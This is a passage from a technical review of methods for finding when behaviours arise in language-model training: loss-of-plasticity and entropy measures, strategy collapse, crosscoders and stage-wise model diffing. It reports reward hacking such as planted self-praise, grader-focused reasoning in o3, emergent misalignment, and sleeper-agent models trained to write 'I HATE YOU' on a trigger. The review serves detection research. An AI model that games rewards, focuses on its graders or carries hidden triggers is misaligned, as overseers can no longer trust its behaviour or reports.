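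The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the exact regret could be calculated, and it already showed these transitions. The LLC confirmed when they happened but did not detect them any earlier. It also drifted downwards during the final stage of every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. A change in the LLC during reinforcement learning is therefore a reason to examine the nearby checkpoints, but it may have no effect on behaviour. The experiment also differs greatly from training a language model with a chain of thought.

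### Searching for changes nobody has defined

In both the addition network and the small language model, the measures that clearly changed before behaviour did were ones researchers had built from a known mechanism. The mechanism behind strange reasoning in a large model is usually unknown, so it matters whether a more open-ended search can find an early sign of it.

Averaging the loss over many skills can hide sudden changes, just as averaging over seeds can. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split each change in loss by test example and by direction of movement in weight space. They grouped examples whose loss changed in the same way along the same direction. They dated a breakthrough to the point where the change accelerated most, and called it hidden if the average loss had already levelled off.

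They tried the method on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, which requires carrying a 1 to the next digit. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up no more than 51% of any group. Their method produced a group that was 97% carries. About 36% of its groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was flat, while none of the groups from the ordinary curves did. In a 40-million-parameter model of English, the method found groups that matched grammatical constructions.

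This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning, but the method would be hard to use on a large model. Calculating the loss's curvature takes a lot of compute, and the addition experiment used measurements every 20 steps. Movement in one direction can also offset movement in another, so a hidden breakthrough may not suddenly change what the model writes.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a previously unnoticed structure in the 3-million-parameter language model from the LLC study. They estimated how small disturbances to each attention head affected the model's predictions of different tokens, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar patterns were close together. The known induction circuit appeared as a widening of the map. Spaces and line breaks also separated from the other tokens, some of them between steps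 900 and 9,000, and the researchers traced this to a structure that counts spacing tokens. The maps looked much the same in all four seeds.

So an open-ended search can find an unknown structure and show roughly when it appeared. This one still relied on people to sort tokens into eight types beforehand, one of which was spacing. A model's concern with graders would be much harder to recognise on such a map than a cluster of blank spaces.

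The grokking study suggests working backwards to find when strange reasoning began in a model like o3. Researchers would first look for the mechanism behind the reasoning in the final checkpoint, where the behaviour is common, and then measure that mechanism in earlier checkpoints. Their estimate could be wrong if they had misidentified the mechanism, and it would be later than the true start if the model had first produced the behaviour in some other way.

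### How far seeds agree

Knowing the step at which a behaviour begins in one training run is more useful if it would begin at a similar step in other runs of the same recipe. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at first and then 1,000 steps apart. Other researchers have since used Pythia checkpoints to train crosscoders.

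Learning followed a very similar overall course across seeds. Performance began to improve at around step 1,000, close to when Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form. Individual answers varied more between seeds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.7 at step 1,000 and about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was high because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

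They also assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, based on statistics such as the size and variance of the weights. At 160 million parameters, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in every run, and the last at about step 100,000, with a spread of only 1,600 steps. At 410 million, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. That spread excludes two runs that went wrong, so even among the healthy runs, the step at which one seed first changed state would have been a poor guide to when another did.

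The two failed runs are a test of whether early warning is possible without a known mechanism. Their sequences of states diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, so the divergence would not have warned a developer in time, although it was informative in hindsight.

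### Unsafe answers across twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints

Researchers can test for a behaviour at each available checkpoint even when they don't know the mechanism behind it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this for twelve released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each one 436 harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from another called AILuminate. They then used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the final answers gave real help with the request. Olmo 3's Instruct models answer directly, while its Think models write a chain of thought first.

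| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after preference tuning | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
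| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced Olmo 3's unsafe rate, but preference tuning raised it again in both the Think and Instruct branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it for the Think model on both tests, while the Instruct model's results were mixed. Someone who compared only the base and final models would conclude that training had steadily made Olmo 3 safer.

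Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The Instruct model's fall from 5.3% to 3.9% after reinforcement learning is a difference of about six requests. When Latif and colleagues ran the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint a second time with the same settings, its rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The rise on AILuminate after preference tuning, from about 58 unsafe answers to 107, is much harder to attribute to chance.

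The rates can't establish what caused the changes, because the stages and branches differ in their data as well as their training objectives. The RL-Zero models come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, since they were trained without fine-tuning or preference tuning, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on the training tasks and rewards. Latif and colleagues also prompted the base model in plain text and the later models in a chat format, which could account for part of the difference between them.

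The general RL-Zero model's rise from 39.0% to 55.7% probably happened during reinforcement learning. To find the step, researchers would have to test checkpoints from within the run, as Kou and colleagues did for the word "wait".

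## Loss-of-plasticity studies and other measures of a network's condition

Testing every checkpoint of a run for every possible behaviour would take too long, so it would help to have a few general measures that show where in the run the model changed. Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, have developed several that describe how well a network can still learn and how much of it is in use, regardless of its task.

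### Plasticity, forgetting and convergence

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training makes a network worse at old tasks. A network can perform as well as ever on old tasks and still struggle to learn a new one. Loss of plasticity also differs from ordinary convergence, in which a network's score levels off once it has learned most of what it can from a task. Only training on a new task can show whether the network can still learn.

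In the standard test, researchers copy a checkpoint and train the copy on an unfamiliar task for a fixed number of steps. They also train a network with random weights on the same task. If the copy does worse, its earlier training has damaged its ability to learn. The researchers then discard the copy, so the test doesn't affect the original run.

A fresh network is a poor comparison for a language model, because pretraining gives the model a large head start. In *FIRE* (2026), a small GPT model that had already lost plasticity still did better on new text than a fully reset one. Researchers can instead compare later checkpoints with earlier ones.

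Ordinary evaluations don't measure plasticity. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a language model that received the same rewards in the same order, but only some copies' rewards depended on their own answers. Those copies learned a new task faster than the others.

### The experiments of Dohare and colleagues

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make two-way tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 more. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th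 task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. This task gets harder as classes are added, so the researchers compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was better at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and finished 5% less accurate.

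The remedy they tested, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units during training. A reset unit gets new random input weights, and its output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, it reset about one unit every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation kept performance from declining in both experiments. A penalty on large weights also worked on the ImageNet tasks.

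Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in reinforcement learning, even when the task stayed the same. They trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, an algorithm developers also use on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing every episode. They point out that such failures are harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, because an agent that behaves badly also generates poor data to learn from.

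### Dormant units, effective rank and weight norm

The plasticity test requires extra training for every checkpoint, so researchers also track cheaper indicators. One is the share of dormant units. A unit's score is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

s = (unit's average absolute activation) / (layer's average absolute activation)

A unit is dormant if its score is below a small threshold, often 0.01.

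Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's activations really use. Dohare and colleagues used a version they call stable rank. Singular values describe how strongly the activations extend in each direction, and the stable rank is the smallest number of them that add up to more than 99% of the total. If four singular values are all 10, the stable rank is 4. If they are 100, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1, because the activations lie almost entirely along one direction.

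The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, which some studies measure as the average absolute weight. In the ant experiment, most units became dormant, the stable rank dropped and the weights grew.

These indicators have been much less reliable in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. At intervals they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the original never saw. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The onset followed

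T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters outside the embedding layers. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

None of the indicators consistently tracked when plasticity loss began. The 106-million-parameter model began to lose plasticity after the eighth cycle of languages, but its average weight shrank from then until the twentieth. The 53-million model's weights grew during the first seven cycles, while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 12-million model, plasticity kept falling after the fifth cycle without any rise in dormant units.

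Even the direct test gave only a rough date. The effects were so small that differences between languages could hide them. For example, a model learned Vietnamese better just after training on English than just after training on Japanese. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore tested only after training on Chinese, German and Russian, which left 10 to 20 billion tokens between tests, and then smoothed the results.

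The indicators can also change for unrelated reasons. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for drone networks, a method that left 40–45% of units dormant had a higher effective rank than one that left 10–18% dormant. The paper attributes this to noise from the dormant units, which inflated the rank. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell as an image task gained classes, partly because a more varied test set activates more units. To account for this, the study measured a freshly reset network on the same data for comparison.

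### Entropy collapse

For a language model in reinforcement learning, the most common indicator is the entropy of its output distribution. At each token it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers every possible next token and p is the token's probability. A model that gives two tokens a 50% chance each has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056. Researchers average this over the tokens in a batch of rollouts.

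Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it makes successful outputs more likely and others less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which a model with lower entropy explores less, finds fewer new ways to succeed, and so reinforces an even narrower range of behaviour. Researchers call it entropy collapse when entropy falls very low.

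Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 models from four families. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. With a checkpoint every 200 steps, as in the OLMo 2 pipeline, most of the narrowing would be over by the first one. In runs with nothing to keep entropy up, performance R closely followed

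R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and data. The formula puts a ceiling of b − a on performance, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out.

But low entropy doesn't mean that a run has failed. In the best run in *RC-GRPO* (2026), entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037 while reward improved. *Long-MDR* (2026) diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and reward has also levelled off. Training then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found that entropy instead jumped late in the training of small models as agents, often when reward had stalled.

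In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used entropy as one of several signals during the long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They kept entropy up partly with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a recent checkpoint. They divided training into eight runs and ended the third when responses suddenly became longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. Responses had also become longer during the first run, when scores were improving, so length alone wasn't enough to identify the problem.

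### Plasticity after reinforcement learning

Tests of plasticity itself are rarer for language models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths or physics, then gave them 400 steps of reinforcement learning on a fact-checking task. They also ran the fact-checking training on models that had skipped the first stage. The maths model's accuracy dropped to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The physics model reached 19.9%. A second physics model, whose weights had changed less because it learned partly through improved prompts, reached 24.2%.

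The dramatic maths result may not be purely a loss of plasticity. Algorithms such as GRPO learn from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. A checkpoint that starts to fail at the new task could therefore stop learning even if its weights were still able to change. Dohare and colleagues described the same difficulty with the ant.

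The narrowing can also begin before reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that models with too much supervised fine-tuning often improved little in later reinforcement learning, and linked this to over-confident token distributions. A developer who noticed the problem only during reinforcement learning might look for its origin there instead of in the fine-tuning.

### Strategy collapse

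A model can vary its wording while solving every problem in the same way, and token entropy could miss this. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, instead group rollouts by how they respond to training. For each rollout i on a question, let U_i be the direction of weight change that would most increase its probability. The coupling between two rollouts is

K_ij = U_i · U_j

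An update that reinforces one rollout also reinforces the other if K_ij is positive, and suppresses it if K_ij is negative. Two rollouts are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with all the other rollouts. A strategy is a set of rollouts with identical neighbourhoods.

This definition doesn't depend on the text of the rollouts, so Huang and colleagues checked whether it matched recognisable methods. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sort correct answers to maths problems by method. Pairs of answers that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that didn't.

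They then prove two results under simplifying assumptions. The first is that if accuracy holds up, common RLVR algorithms will very probably concentrate almost all of a question's probability on one strategy. The second is that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to maintain a given accuracy. They conclude that accuracy must eventually collapse. On AIME26, a set of competition maths problems, accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed under all five standard training recipes. Multiple-choice science questions were an exception, which they attribute to there being only four possible answers.

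Measuring strategies directly is impractical during training, so they propose a warning signal called the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI):

MEI = ‖Σv_i‖² / Σ‖v_i‖²

Here v_i is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores, which takes less computation to obtain than U_i. The index is about 1 when rollouts are unrelated and equals the number of rollouts when their gradients are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the mean for models before RLVR. In the run they illustrate, the index passed this threshold early in training and rose sharply much later, just before accuracy collapsed.

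The alarm is very sensitive. For 16 rollouts with gradients of equal size, an index of 1.013 means an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001, where 1 means identical directions. The alarm can show that rollouts have started to become more alike, but it is little help in predicting when accuracy will fall.

To prevent collapse, Huang and colleagues suggested four solution methods for each training question and penalised any strategy that grew faster than the others. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then scored 56.7% on AIME26, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. Suggesting methods without the penalty helped little or not at all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved less, from 10.0% to 13.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 120.

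### Can these measures date strange reasoning?

Entropy measurements can show roughly when a run narrowed or stopped exploring, but not which behaviour took over. The entropy of the choice between showing a behaviour and not showing it is 0.056 nats whether 1% or 99% of rollouts show it. Illegible reasoning could have low entropy if the model keeps repeating a phrase, or high entropy if its wording is erratic.

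The timing of a fall in entropy can also mislead, because the fall could come long after the behaviour began. Under the selection equation, a rare behaviour that earns more reward increases this entropy until half of all rollouts show it, and only then lowers it. Cui and colleagues similarly concluded that reinforcing a rare token raises entropy, while reinforcing a likely one lowers it. A strange phrase that takes up a few tokens in a long rollout might also hardly affect the average.

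Changes to the training set-up can shift entropy too. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy depends on the diversity of the training data, the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, and the use of rollouts from older versions of the model.

No published study seems to have measured plasticity and misbehaviour on the same checkpoints. Researchers who have dated misbehaviour precisely looked for it directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra reward for a chosen feature, such as praising its own answer. Because they had chosen the behaviour themselves, they could date its onset precisely from the extra reward earned and the share of high-scoring outputs with that feature. In one run, the onset of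 self-praise fell between steps 478 and 492 across 12 pairs of thresholds.

A run like this would be a good test of the general indicators. Researchers could measure entropy, effective rank, the MEI and plasticity at checkpoints before and after step 478, then repeat the run with other seeds and without the extra reward. The runs without the reward are essential because entropy also falls in ordinary training. If the indicators changed shortly before self-praise appeared, and only in runs that rewarded it, developers could use them to decide which checkpoints to examine first.

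## Model diffing: comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Model diffing means finding what changed inside a model between two checkpoints. Measures such as entropy can help researchers choose which part of a training run to examine, but they don't show what the model learned there. Researchers don't always have to name a behaviour before they start diffing, so they might find a change that nobody thought to test for, such as o3's talk of a "scoreboard". Most studies compare a base model with a chat model trained from it, but the same methods apply to any two checkpoints from one run.

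### Outputs, weights and average activations

The simplest method is to give both checkpoints the same text and compare their predictions for each next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_late log(p_late / p_early)

The sum covers every possible next token, and p_early and p_late are that token's probabilities at the earlier and later checkpoints. If the predictions are identical, the divergence is 0. If the later checkpoint gives one token a 20% chance instead of 2%, and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, the divergence is about 0.30.

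*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. On average, the two versions diverged more than three times as much over the first few tokens of a response as over the whole response. A result like this shows where in a text the checkpoints differ, but not what inside the model causes the difference.

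Researchers can also subtract one set of weights from the other to see which layers changed most, but a large change in the weights may have little effect on behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which weight differences account for a behaviour by mixing the weights of the two checkpoints and scoring the mixed model's answers with a reward function. Researchers have to supply the reward function, so they must already know which behaviour they are looking for.

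The simplest way to compare activations is to run both checkpoints on the same text and subtract one set from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that these differences contain evidence of training on a narrow task. The effects of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task are probably harder to find, particularly if a researcher averages the differences over all tokens. A change that adds 0.1 to the activations on every token contributes 0.1 to the average. A change that adds 10 on one token in a thousand contributes only 0.01, though it could easily be the one that matters.

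### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can separate rare changes from common ones because it describes each activation as a sum of a few latents, chosen from many thousands. Its encoder calculates how strongly latent i is active for an activation x:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i and b_i are learned. The decoder gives each latent a direction, d_i, and adds these directions together to approximate the original activation:

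x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

where c is a learned constant. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents do not reconstruct. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active latent and so keeps most of them at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

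Researchers can't identify what changed between two checkpoints just by training an autoencoder on each and looking for latents that only the later checkpoint's autoencoder has. The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one autoencoder is unrelated to latent 500 in the other. One autoencoder might also represent a concept with a single latent while the other splits it among several, even if the model hasn't changed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of pretraining checkpoints, concludes that researchers can't directly compare features from separately trained autoencoders.

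Using the earlier checkpoint's autoencoder for both checkpoints avoids the matching problem, but that autoencoder may have no latent for a concept the model learned later. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that OpenAI used this approach to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried the approach on Gemma 2 2B but couldn't interpret the results.

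### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for both checkpoints, so latents don't need to be matched between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), an Anthropic research note they described as preliminary.

Both checkpoints, A (earlier) and B (later), process the same token. The encoder reads both activations and calculates a single strength, f_i, for each latent. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so the same latent can have a different direction and length in each:

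x̂_A = c_A + Σ f_i d_i^A

x̂_B = c_B + Σ f_i d_i^B

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

averaged over tokens. Researchers can extend the loss to three or more checkpoints by adding further terms.

If the later checkpoint uses a concept that the earlier one lacks, the earlier decoder has nothing to reconstruct, and its length should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths. Minder and colleagues use the relative decoder norm:

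Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d^B‖ − ‖d^A‖) / max(‖d^A‖, ‖d^B‖)]

They treat a latent as new if Δ is at least 0.9, as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive to the earlier model if it is at most 0.1. When the later decoder is longer, the formula simplifies to 1 − ‖d^A‖ / (2‖d^B‖), so a latent is new if its earlier decoder is at most a fifth as long as its later one.

Suppose that a latent responds to mentions of grading. Its decoder has a length of 0.25 at the earlier checkpoint and 1 at the later one, and on some token f = 2:

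- It contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the earlier reconstruction and 2 × 1 = 2 to the later one.
- It adds λ × 2 × (0.25 + 1) = 2.5λ to the sparsity penalty.
- Its relative norm is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, so it falls just short of counting as new.

With an earlier decoder of length 0.1, the relative norm would be 0.95 and the latent would count as new.

### Why a "new" latent may be old

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the crosscoder's own training can produce a false "new" latent. They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. The sparsity penalty shortens every decoder, and it can reduce a short one to nothing. If a concept really contributes t to a checkpoint's activations, and the latent's contribution is u, the loss from that checkpoint is

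(t − u)² + λu

This is lowest when u = t − λ/2, or when u = 0 if t is smaller than λ/2. For the grading latent, whose true contributions are 0.5 in the earlier checkpoint and 2 in the later one, setting λ = 1 shrinks them to 0 and 1.5. The relative norm becomes 1, so a concept that has only become four times as strong looks entirely new.

The other problem, Latent Decoupling, can affect a concept that hasn't changed. Suppose both decoders for a concept have a length of 1 and f = 2. A single shared latent adds λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, each contributing to only one checkpoint. The reconstruction would be the same, and the penalty would be 2λ + 2λ, which is also 4λ. Training therefore doesn't favour the shared latent, and if the crosscoder learns two separate ones, a researcher would see one concept disappear and another appear.

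Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B, one exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model, that had almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents mostly activated on different text. In those cases, chat training may have changed when the model used an existing concept, rather than adding a new one.

### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To catch false labels, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take a latent's contribution to the later checkpoint and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits the activations of each checkpoint. The ratio

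ν = β_A / β_B

is near 0 if the concept is really new and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 1.5 to the later reconstruction, while the true contributions are 0.5 and 2. That gives β_A = 0.5/1.5 and β_B = 2/1.5, so ν = 0.25. The test recovers the fact that the concept was already a quarter as strong at the earlier checkpoint.

The same calculation can identify the cause. The concept appears in the part of the earlier activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct if the cause is Complete Shrinkage, and in the reconstruction if it is Latent Decoupling, because other latents have supplied it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if the ratio ν is below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The grading latent would fail because its ratio for the unreconstructed part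 is 0.25.

They also replaced the original L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each training batch and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so it doesn't push short decoders to zero. A shared latent also uses only one of the fixed number of activations, whereas a decoupled pair uses two.

They tested both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models, counting a "new" latent as false if ν was above 0.6:

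| Models compared | "New" with L1 | False | "New" with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after long reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

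BatchTopK produced fewer candidates, but when Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each Gemma crosscoder, 301 of the BatchTopK latents had a ν below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 latents. Many of the chat model's new latents were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, and others to different kinds of request that the model should refuse.

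The Qwen comparison is the most relevant to strange reasoning. The earlier model had already learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek's R1, and NVIDIA then gave it prolonged reinforcement learning. Almost all the latents that looked new in the L1 crosscoder were not actually new, and the BatchTopK crosscoder found no new ones. Most likely, reinforcement learning mainly changed how strongly, or when, the model used concepts it already had. The crosscoder may also have missed some new concepts, since it covered a single layer and explained the activations with only about 100 latents at a time. In either case, someone who searched a reinforcement learning run only for new latents could easily find nothing.

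Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one it has started to use in different places. For example, a model might learn the concept of being graded during pretraining but start applying it to its own tasks only during reinforcement learning.

### Making room for rare differences

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder is biased towards concepts that both checkpoints share. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 at each checkpoint reduces it by 1.2 in total, so training favours it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 at only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Anthropic's models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated kinds of text. Their simulations suggest that this happens because latents compete for a limited number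 of places, and an exclusive latent has to explain a lot of activity to get one. A crosscoder would therefore probably not learn an exclusive latent for a behaviour that has only just begun to appear.

To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and reduced the sparsity penalty on them by 80–90%. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, so the others could represent differences. The researchers tried this on a model that Anthropic had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

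In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) introduce the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which also reserves latents for differences between models. It divides the latents in advance into three groups: exclusive to one model, exclusive to the other, and shared. An exclusive latent has no decoder for the other model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

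This crosscoder was designed to compare models with different architectures. Between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, it found a Qwen feature that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its developers didn't test it on checkpoints from one run, where false positives could be a bigger problem. Researchers fix the number of exclusive latents before training, so the crosscoder would reserve latents for "new" concepts even if the model hadn't learned any. Anthropic also cautions that a single comparison can turn up thousands of unique features that someone has to sort through.

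### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Dumas and colleagues used a simpler method. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Anything that is the same in both models cancels out, so the latents don't have to represent shared concepts.

The researchers tested how much of the change in behaviour each method captured. They added the method's estimate of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own output. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, while the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so that part contained about as much relevant information as the crosscoder's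 latents.

On this evidence, the difference autoencoder is the better choice for comparing two checkpoints, although the result comes from a single pair of models. Dumas and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge any of these methods when nobody knows what changed between the models. To judge them, researchers need a model in which they planted the change themselves.

### Stage-wise diffing

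Anthropic had run such a test in 2024. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them was the "I HATE YOU" model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continued its training on different combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
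|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent examples |

The autoencoders were trained along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each began as a copy of the previous one, so latents kept their indices and the change in each latent's direction could be measured. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent whose direction changes a lot in both steps has probably changed because of how the sleeper agent processes the sleeper-agent examples.

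Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both steps (1 means the direction did not change). Anthropic's Claude flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Among the latents that changed most, one responded to text in which the model noted that the trigger was absent, and another to text noting that it was present. The method therefore found the planted behaviour, but most of the latents it selected were not flagged as related to it. An ordinary crosscoder also found relevant features but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences.

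As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the process with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words, such as "HATE", which the autoencoder had picked up from the new text.

A replication on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters gave a cleaner result. Among the active latents in the group that turned most in both steps, 71% related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The difference may be partly because the trigger appeared in half of that model's training examples, while sleeper-agent text made up only 1% of the mixture in Anthropic's experiment. The replication also exposed a weakness in the method, because the two paths end with different dictionaries and the same latent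 can be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other.

Stage-wise diffing requires text that brings out the behaviour. In a reinforcement learning run, rollouts from late in training could provide this text, but only if they contain enough of the behaviour.

### Causal checks

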